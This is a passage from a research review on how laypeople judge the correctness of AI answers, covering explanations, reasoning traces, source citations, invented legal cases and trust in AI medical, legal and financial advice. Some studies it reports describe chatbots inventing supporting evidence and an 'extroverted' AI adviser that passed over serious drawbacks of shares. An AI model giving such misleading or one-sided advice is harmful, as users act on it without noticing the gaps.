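People who read traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who read two-sided explanations. The two groups told right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On $d'$, which measures this ability separately from willingness to accept answers, traces scored 0.57 and two-sided explanations 0.54.

The paper's statistical tests, which adjust for differences between participants and between problems, support a narrower claim. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). The odds of judging correctly were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). But accuracy (p = 0.93) and acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14) did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and traces. Even the two significant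 results are fragile. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the researchers ran 12 such comparisons, so one could easily reach significance by chance. In simple comparisons without the adjustments, the confidence intervals all included zero.

The participants most like a layperson with a medical question were those who said they could not solve the problem. Among them, 58.9% of judgements were correct with the trace, 57.0% with the summary, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 51.2% with the one-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone. The differences among the top three are too small to be meaningful. With the one-sided explanation, which is closest to what a chatbot gives when asked to justify an answer, these participants did barely better than chance.

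The study also provides a rough measure of whether wrong answers came with visibly worse explanations. After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. With one-sided explanations, they said yes for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so these explanations seemed almost equally helpful in both cases. For traces, the figures were 62% and 51%. The gap was 4 points for summaries and 7 for two-sided explanations. These figures are calculated from the study's published percentages.

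A raw trace includes false starts and second thoughts, so readers may notice when the reasoning is confused, while a model told to defend an answer leaves such signs out. The 11-point gap for traces could still be due to chance, and people may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. People found the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written them without seeing the trace. The companies behind the leading models usually show users a summary instead of the trace.

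### Which flaws readers notice

Readers seem to catch wrong answers most often by noticing that the explanation contradicts itself. In Si and colleagues' study, this was the most common reason people judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, accounting for 40.7% of cases. Readers could spot one such contradiction without knowing anything about its subject, the American judge Charles Evans Hughes. ChatGPT rejected the claim that he had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx.

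In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with inconsistent ones. In one inconsistent explanation, the AI, Theta, said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more sceptical.

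Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted flaws in explanations of an AI's moral judgements. They showed each of 800 people one explanation of a judgement about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Flaw in the explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
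| A contradiction | 69.0% |

These people could see that a detail was invented because they had the picture and the text in front of them, which a patient reading about a drug trial usually can't do. The question also prompted them to look for errors, which a chatbot doesn't normally do. Omissions were the hardest errors to spot and the most common flaw in the unedited explanations that Park and colleagues collected from six models. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed how much they agreed with the AI or trusted it.

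Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. This would be easy and would probably help, since none of their 12 explanations of right answers contained one. But it would have missed nine of the 12 wrong answers, and users might trust an answer because it had no warning. Better models presumably produce fewer contradictions, so readers would see fewer of the errors they are good at catching.

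### The price of hearing both sides

In a two-sided explanation, a single model argues both for and against an answer. This resembles a debate between two AI systems before a judge, except that neither side replies to the other. It can help people even when there is no visible mistake, if the model can argue better for the truth than against it. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT sometimes could. In 26.9% of the cases they analysed, people noticed that both arguments led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT agreed with a claim that the researchers had told it to refute.

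At other times it made up supporting evidence. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The argument against the claim correctly ranked Torre fifth, while the argument for it repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right without looking it up.

In Palod and colleagues' example of a two-sided explanation, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but none that the AI had made. A mathematician would see that this was no objection, but a layperson may see only several reasons for doubt and reject the correct answer.

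This is the main cost. Compared with an ordinary explanation, the two-sided version in Si and colleagues' study raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. The gain outweighs the loss only if

$$21(1-a) > 14a,$$

where $a$ is the share of the AI's answers that are right. That means $a$ must be below 60%. The same calculation with Palod and colleagues' figures gives about 64%. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, those who read ordinary explanations would be correct about 84% of the time and those who read both sides about 72%. For each additional error they caught, readers of both sides would reject about 13 additional right answers.

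Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's second choice as well as its first, but only when its confidence fell below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. They became more suspicious of the AI but were not necessarily able to find the right answer themselves. The method also does not address errors that the AI makes confidently.

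### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer first, so that they think about the problem and have something to compare with the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think in this way can reduce overreliance. They also cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which several interventions reduced overreliance on language models but did not make people's reliance more appropriate. Someone who becomes more reluctant to accept any advice will catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

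Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
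|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. The larger loss came earlier, when people kept their own answers instead of adopting the AI's. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt an answer that conflicted with theirs. Every group had to answer first, so the experiment can't show how much that requirement contributed to their reluctance to switch. The result is consistent with the hotel-review study, in which people also answered first and mostly kept their answers.

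Answering first is most useful to people who have some chance of being right, which many patients don't.

### Problems that readers can check for themselves

Cohen and colleagues also found the clearest case of explanations helping. They gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, of which the AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers counted a wrong answer as corrected only if the participant rejected it and found the right one. A fourth group, which saw the AI's probability for each option, was correct 47.0% of the time.

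| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With a short expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%, and people can't be expected to beat that score just by deferring to it. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the errors, but the gain in accuracy was large and statistically significant.

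An LSAT question is unusually easy to check because it contains all the facts needed to answer it. If an explanation claims that one statement follows from another, the reader can reread both and judge whether it does, without knowing any law. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, but the reader had to match a description in words to a pattern of shapes. In a separate experiment with those puzzles, people who read explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an older model, so the task may not be the whole reason for the difference.

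The form of the explanation seems to matter too. The short expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which explaining the AI's answers to LSAT questions made people less accurate when those answers were wrong. These explanations were at most two sentences long, or written to match that style, so they gave readers few steps to check. A fuller argument gives a careful reader more places to find a mistake, but length alone is not enough when the reader can't follow the mathematics, as with the exam problems.

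Book reviews were the exception in Bansal and colleagues' study. When the AI misjudged a review, highlighting the words behind its answer raised people's accuracy by about five points. People working alone would have avoided most of these errors. A reader who saw the AI call a review positive because of one cheerful phrase could read the rest and disagree.

Laypeople can check some expert advice against the material it is based on. If a chatbot tells a tenant that their lease allows them to leave after six months and cites the clause, the tenant can read that clause and the ones around it. They may still miss a law that overrides the lease, because it wouldn't appear in the lease. A chatbot's explanation of a heart recording may be just as detailed, but few patients could check it against the recording.

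## Checking an answer against its sources

A tenant can check a chatbot's answer by reading the clause it is based on. Even people who could not have found the answer themselves can do this, as long as reading the source is easier than finding the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had sources, though most participants never opened one. How much checking sources helps laypeople depends on how much time and effort it takes and how many errors it would catch.

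### Cheaper to check than to work out

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it helps them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Someone who doubts this has to search the maze, dead ends included. If the system also draws its route, they only have to check whether the line crosses a wall. On this view it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer, because a tenant can check a cited clause just as well if the chatbot guessed first and found the clause afterwards.

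The maze check works in only one direction, because a route that crosses a wall shows that the drawing is wrong but not that the maze has no way out. Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would hardly help people decide which of three exits is nearest, because they would still have to find the other two routes themselves. A borrower whose chatbot recommends one of three mortgages has the same problem, and needs a table of the fees on all three to check that the recommended one is the cheapest.

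Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of opinion. They classified the short explanations of LSAT logic questions as not allowing it. Cohen and colleagues later found that longer explanations of such questions helped people outperform the AI. That fits the theory if the longer explanations were easier to check, but a fair test would measure the effort of checking separately, for example by timing people as they check.

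The argument also suggests a rule for when checking is worth the trouble. Let $a$ be the share of such answers that are right, $L$ what the user would lose by acting on a wrong one, $s$ the share of wrong answers that a check would catch, and $c$ the cost of the check in time, money and effort. Checking pays when

$$(1-a)\,s\,L > c.$$

The left side is the expected loss that checking avoids. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that they can leave after six months. Such answers are right 95% of the time, and a mistake would cost £2,000 in rent. Reading the lease would catch 80% of the errors and take five minutes, which the tenant values at £3. The check saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80, so it is well worth doing. With a model that is right 99.9% of the time, it would save only £1.60, and the tenant could sensibly skip it, though more of the remaining errors would then go unnoticed.

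A link to the right page makes checking easier, and a highlighted sentence makes it easier still. Neither helps a patient who can't read a heart recording. For that patient $s$ is close to zero, so checking isn't worthwhile however much is at stake. The rule also depends on people knowing roughly how often the model is wrong, since someone who thinks it is never wrong will never check.

### Reviewing debt cases with quotations from the file

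*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that a Stanford group designed to make checking easy. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, a court can order them to pay without hearing their side, which is called a default judgment. In Los Angeles County, only 6% of the people whom companies sue over debts respond, and court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

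The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted such judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. In 4% of cases, major defects should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less, and in 32%, the company should have had to correct errors before getting a judgment.

The tool, called the Default Assistant, looks for evidence on seven legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. For each requirement, the software retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model (GPT-4.1) copies out the passages and tables that bear on it. The software then searches for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to write a verdict and a short explanation. Users see the verdict, explanation and passages, and can open the page of the file with the quotation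 highlighted. Checking the passages before writing the verdict keeps out invented quotations, though the model can still misread a genuine one or miss another that matters.

Sixty-six law students reviewed cases after 80 minutes of training. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, gave them up to ten minutes per case, and compared 204 reviews from each group.

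| What the reviewer had to confirm | Accuracy of students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn evidence supports the date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Sworn evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Sworn evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
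| Sworn evidence shows every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| A contract or statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Someone who knows the records signed a declaration under penalty of perjury | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| The company asks for no more than it did in its original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster across the seven requirements. The accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the payment date, the balance and the address. A reviewer may have to search many pages for these facts but can confirm them quickly once the right passage is on the screen. Tracing the owners of a debt takes more reasoning, and for that requirement neither the accuracy gain nor the time saved was statistically significant.

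On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. The differences were not significant, but they are some sign that the students were checking the assistant's answers and not only deferring to them.

To measure overreliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the cases the assistant got wrong and compared students who saw its recommendation with students who had reviewed the same cases alone. Those who saw it tended to be right slightly less often, so it probably caused some errors. They still caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. Judging from the accuracy figures, only about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations were wrong, which is too few to show much about any single requirement.

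The physicians who used CORA caught a much smaller share of its errors, but the students had an easier task. Each question had only two possible answers, and the students' file contained the evidence needed to choose between them.

The experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. It also provides little direct evidence about laypeople, because the participants were law students who knew legal terms, had practised on real cases and had printed notes beside them. Lawyers and court staff had also already broken the law down into specific questions. Someone being sued over an old credit-card debt has none of these advantages. They could probably compare two dates if a chatbot told them about the four-year limit, but they might not recognise a gap in the debt's chain of owners. Untrained people could gain more than the students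 because they know less to begin with, or they could gain less because they can't judge the quotations.

### Highlights, links and summaries

Highlighting relevant passages in a document may help readers more than summarizing it. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Highlighting cut the time the students needed by 30% without a measurable drop in quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This may be because readers who want to check a summary have to find the relevant passage in the complaint, while a highlight already marks it.

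The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* describes a similar result from an experiment without AI. American companies with more than 15 pages of risk warnings in their annual reports must add a two-page summary. Researchers showed a realistic report to 100 retail investors (individuals investing their own money). The summary did not significantly change how risky the investors thought the company was (p = 0.456). Links between the warnings and the related lines of the financial statements raised their risk ratings (p = 0.007), and the researchers considered the higher ratings appropriate for this company.

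The links made no significant difference to 92 professional investors, perhaps because professionals already connect the warnings with the numbers. If so, the links gave laypeople some of what professionals get from experience. Higher risk ratings don't necessarily lead to better investments, though.

Links can also show how a chatbot arrived at a number. In one experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them wrong, about visitors to an online shop. The scale ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

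| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement with the computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement with a panel showing the steps of the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The panel marked the errors in red, so participants may have deferred to the marking, even though the results look excellent. The code is better evidence that people checked the answers, because nothing in it was marked. People who saw it rated wrong statements far below correct ones, although 16 of the 30 had little or no programming experience. One wrong statement was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the code's result was 1,844. Anyone can compare those two numbers, but all the participants had jobs involving data analysis, so they were probably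 more at ease with such output than most people.

Detailed evidence helps people less when they have no time to use it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with PaperTrail, a tool that breaks a model's answer into claims and shows which ones the cited papers support and what the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit a language model's text about scientific papers, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. With PaperTrail, their trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text.

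The system was slow, and the researchers had only about 20 minutes per task. One of them explained, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail made them more aware that the model could be wrong, but checking its answers still took too long. A layperson, who reads scientific papers more slowly, would need even more time.

### Invented cases in court

Sometimes the source an AI cites doesn't exist. In the best-known example, a Manhattan judge punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 decisions in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

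Hicks notes that most of them involve people representing themselves. In Canada, self-represented litigants accounted for 87 of the 111 decisions (78.4%) that Law360 Canada counted between 2024 and March 2026.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Meanwhile, KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two Californian counties. Invented cases therefore probably appear in only a small share of AI-assisted filings, and Charlotin doesn't consider them a major problem.

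The counts are a minimum, however. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. As Law360 Canada points out, nobody can count the fakes that got past both the judge and the other side. Courts have trained readers with a reason to look for fakes, but a patient who gets an invented medical study from a chatbot usually has no opponent who will check it.

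An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to catch. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, offers free tools for checking citations against real court records. Missing an invented case can be expensive. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that courts have fined at least 24 self-represented Americans over their use of AI since the second half of 2023. By the cost rule, nearly all of them should have looked up their cases. Those who didn't may not have known that chatbots invent cases, or where to check them.

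### Real sources that mislead

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Charlotin lists misrepresented cases separately from fabricated ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of the firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in a court filing didn't exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, which were real. Similarly, CORA's passages misled some physicians by seeming to support a wrong answer.

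Legal research tools that search a database before answering have the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better. But if models now invent fewer cases, misdescribed cases probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors. These are worse for a layperson because a quick search, which would expose an invented case, shows that the case exists and so seems to confirm the answer.

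A list of sources can also be accurate but leave out most of the evidence. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, put 20 medical questions to three chatbots in July 2026 and asked for original studies. The questions came from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers try to find every study that meets set criteria.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
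|---|---|---|---|
| Studies cited per answer | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Share of Cochrane's studies found per answer | 63.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Citations to publications that don't exist, all answers | 0 | 23 | 0 |

On average, the chatbots' answers included 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used. The researchers matched 7,676 citations to real studies and found only 23 invented ones, so leaving out studies is now a much bigger problem than inventing them. Answers included 36.1% of Cochrane's studies when the user claimed to be a patient and 42.8% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the rest of the request was the same.

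Missing 60% of the studies may be less serious than it sounds, because the chatbots favoured larger trials, which usually count for most in a review. The odds that a chatbot would cite a trial rose by 50% with each doubling of the trial's size. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbots' conclusions were right. They also told the chatbots not to use reviews, although a real patient would do well to ask for the Cochrane review.

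A patient can't discover an omission by checking the studies a chatbot cites. Asking another chatbot can help, but how much depends on which one the patient used first. Across all the answers, the three chatbots cited 328 of Cochrane's 442 studies at least once, and ChatGPT alone cited 303. Someone who started with Gemini could have found many more of these studies by asking ChatGPT, but Claude and Gemini together would have added only 25 to ChatGPT's.

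Other sources are hard to understand even when patients can easily open them. The chatbots cited 143 studies that Cochrane's reviewers had considered and rejected, 37 of them because of their design, which may have meant, for example, that patients weren't assigned to treatments at random. Some of these studies may still have been relevant, since the questions were broader than the reviews. But a patient who opened one might find the result that the chatbot had reported and not see why it might prove little. The patient would need to know that people who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't. A chatbot could explain this, but the patient would have to think to ask.

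### What people do with AI legal advice

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026 about using AI for their own legal problems. Only 17.3% of the accounts mentioned any independent check, whether against a legal source, with a professional or with another model. In 9.8%, the person had compared several models. In 19.6%, they had asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was still time to change course.

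Owens and colleagues conclude that these users mostly didn't verify the advice. The evidence doesn't quite show this. Someone may look up a case without mentioning it, so the figures are a lower bound, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge. But some of the reported checks were weak, such as comparing one chatbot's answer with another's. Asking Reddit worked better in legal forums, where 65.9% of comments discussed the substance of the problem, than in forums about AI, where posts attracted far more comments but 11.3% of them did.

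Some of the errors would have been easy to catch. Wrong or invented law or citations came up in 13.1% of the accounts. One user nearly failed to serve papers on the person they were suing because they relied on a court address the AI had invented. The right address was presumably on the court's website.

Good outcomes can't replace these checks. Among the accounts with a clear outcome, favourable ones outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1, but people may be more likely to post about their wins. One landlord dropped a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited the law in a lawyer's style. Such a letter can work even if the law in it is wrong, because the tenant appears to have a lawyer. A tenant who wins this way may check the next letter less carefully.

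### Which claims a layperson can check

Fok and Weld connect their argument to older research on how groups solve problems. One person can convince the others of a correct answer if they have enough information to settle the question and know enough to recognise the answer. These conditions hold for arithmetic but not for matters of taste. Professional advice usually combines claims a client could settle by looking in one place with claims that depend on judgement.

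| Claim | Where a client can look | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Your last payment was in December 2022." | The account statement | Whether another document gives a different date |
| "Your lease lets you leave after six months." | The clause and those around it | Whether a law overrides the lease |
| "This earlier case supports you." | The court's decision | Whether its facts are close enough, and whether later courts disagreed |
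| "You will probably win." | No single place | How the judge will weigh all the evidence, including the other side's |
| "You will probably recover within a year." | No single place | The patient's other conditions, and chance |

Highlighting and links help most with the payment date and the lease, and less with the earlier case, because the client has to understand the decision. The predictions have no source sentence to highlight, and even the eventual outcome doesn't settle whether a prediction was sound. Fok and Weld give the example of forecasting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on things that neither the person nor the AI can know. Similarly, a forecast that gave a patient an 80% chance of recovery may have been excellent even if the patient didn't recover.

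Clients can still check some of the facts behind a prediction. Suppose a chatbot tells a debtor in Los Angeles that they will probably lose because the company sued within four years of the last payment. If the statements in the file show that the last payment was five years before the lawsuit, the chatbot's reason is wrong and the debtor may have a complete defence. If the chatbot has the dates right, the debtor has only confirmed that this defence won't work, and still has to trust the chatbot about the rest of the case.

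## How well laypeople's confidence matches the accuracy of AI advice

A debtor who has checked the dates in the file still has to decide how far to trust the chatbot on everything else. Good calibration helps, but being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones is more useful, because the debtor can then take the doubtful answers to a lawyer. People who use AI also judge how well they have done with its help, and those who overrate their AI-assisted work may never call a lawyer.

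### What models know and what people think they know

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and researchers can often see these probabilities. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether the probability was 46% or 99%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures how much information users lose this way.

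In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers then scored both people and models by a statistic called the area under the curve:

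$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in a right answer} > \text{confidence in a wrong answer}),$$

where the two answers are picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

| AUC | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, AUC can be converted to $d'$, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as $\sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$. This gives a $d'$ between 0.3 and 0.4 for people and between 0.9 and 1.1 for the models. The models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but people's confidence reflected very little of it.

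People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, but the choice of questions may explain this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread the models' probabilities evenly from low to high, so the set included many hard ones. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on this set but might be well calibrated in daily life. The choice of questions explains the low AUC less well, because AUC doesn't depend on what share of the answers is right.

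A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest responses.

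Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report what looks like the same effect, but their raters were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the study can't show how people react. The raters judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. Their average confidence in wrong judgements rose from 3.46 out of 5, when they saw only the forecast and the data behind it, to 3.90 when they also saw how much each input had mattered, how accurate the forecasts usually were, and a narrative written by a language model.

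The narrative wasn't the main cause either, since confidence in wrong judgements had already reached 3.83 before the researchers added it. Calibration did improve in the fullest condition, but only to the point where confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between the two rose from −0.31, meaning that the raters were more confident when they were wrong, to 0.04.

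The study's most useful idea is its placebo, a narrative about a different week's forecast. Raters given the placebo had an average confidence of 3.90, compared with 3.95 with the correct narrative and 3.81 with none. Repeating this test with human raters would show how much of their confidence comes from an explanation's content and how much from simply being given one.

### Medical answers from doctors and from GPT-3

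Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply. GPT-3 answered the same questions, and four physicians classed 56% of its answers as accurate and the rest as inaccurate. The researchers then showed 96 laypeople a mixture of answers without naming the source.

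| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Felt they understood it (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 | 3.68 |

People rated GPT-3's accurate answers only eight points higher than its inaccurate ones. Given GPT-3's actual mix of accurate and inaccurate answers, about 42% of the answers people judged valid would have been inaccurate, though this share would be far lower with a more accurate model.

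The comparison with doctors is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The difference between doctors' answers and GPT-3's inaccurate ones was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in willingness to follow the advice. The "inaccurate" answers also included those that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Some of the doctors' posts were hurried and full of typing errors, and laypeople found them harder to understand. Six other physicians who graded both sets without knowing who wrote each answer found no significant difference in accuracy, so laypeople who preferred GPT-3's answers were not clearly choosing worse medical advice.

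Another 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at around 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

### Legal advice with the source hidden

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison in law. ChatGPT and three British lawyers gave short advice on 18 problems about traffic, planning and property. Laypeople then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

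| | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, 50 people | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, 78 other people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown, 50 people | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, and the second experiment replicated this. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. Knowing that a lawyer had written the advice may have made people more willing to follow it, or they may have thought they ought to be.

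Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct, so the ratings show a preference but not whether it was misplaced. One pair of answers suggests what could go wrong. A homeowner asked about a metal fence after the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two planning acts and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT's answer would be easy to act on, but following it might lead the homeowner to take down a legal fence.

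Greater length can't explain why readers preferred ChatGPT's advice, which averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170. Simpler wording, which readers found more persuasive in Scharrer's experiments, can't explain it either, because ChatGPT's text was harder to read on a standard measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken complexity as a sign of quality. The lawyers' candour may also have made their advice less appealing. For example, the lawyer advising a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog and then cited a "no pets" clause said that one possible defence was "a hard argument to make". A client who feels less confident after reading that may be better calibrated than one who reads a smoother answer.

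### Advisers that people like

Financial advice gives researchers a clearer standard, because they can decide in advance what suits a particular investor. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people to play investors with set needs, such as steady dividends. Participants told an AI adviser about these needs, discussed four shares with it one at a time, and then ranked the shares. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

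One comparison, with 31 usable participants, varied the adviser's personality. The extroverted adviser was told to be outgoing, agreeable and open, and the conscientious one to be careful and anxious. Participants' rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted adviser (0.12) than to the conscientious one (0.26), but participants were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.88 out of 7). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

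This is the study's most quoted result, but the evidence for it is weak. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. Overall, participants reported about equal emotional trust in the two advisers, and about equal trust in their competence. Emotional trust was higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose needs both advisers had recorded correctly, and that was one of 14 comparisons of ratings. The difference in willingness to use the adviser again is more convincing (p = 0.005).

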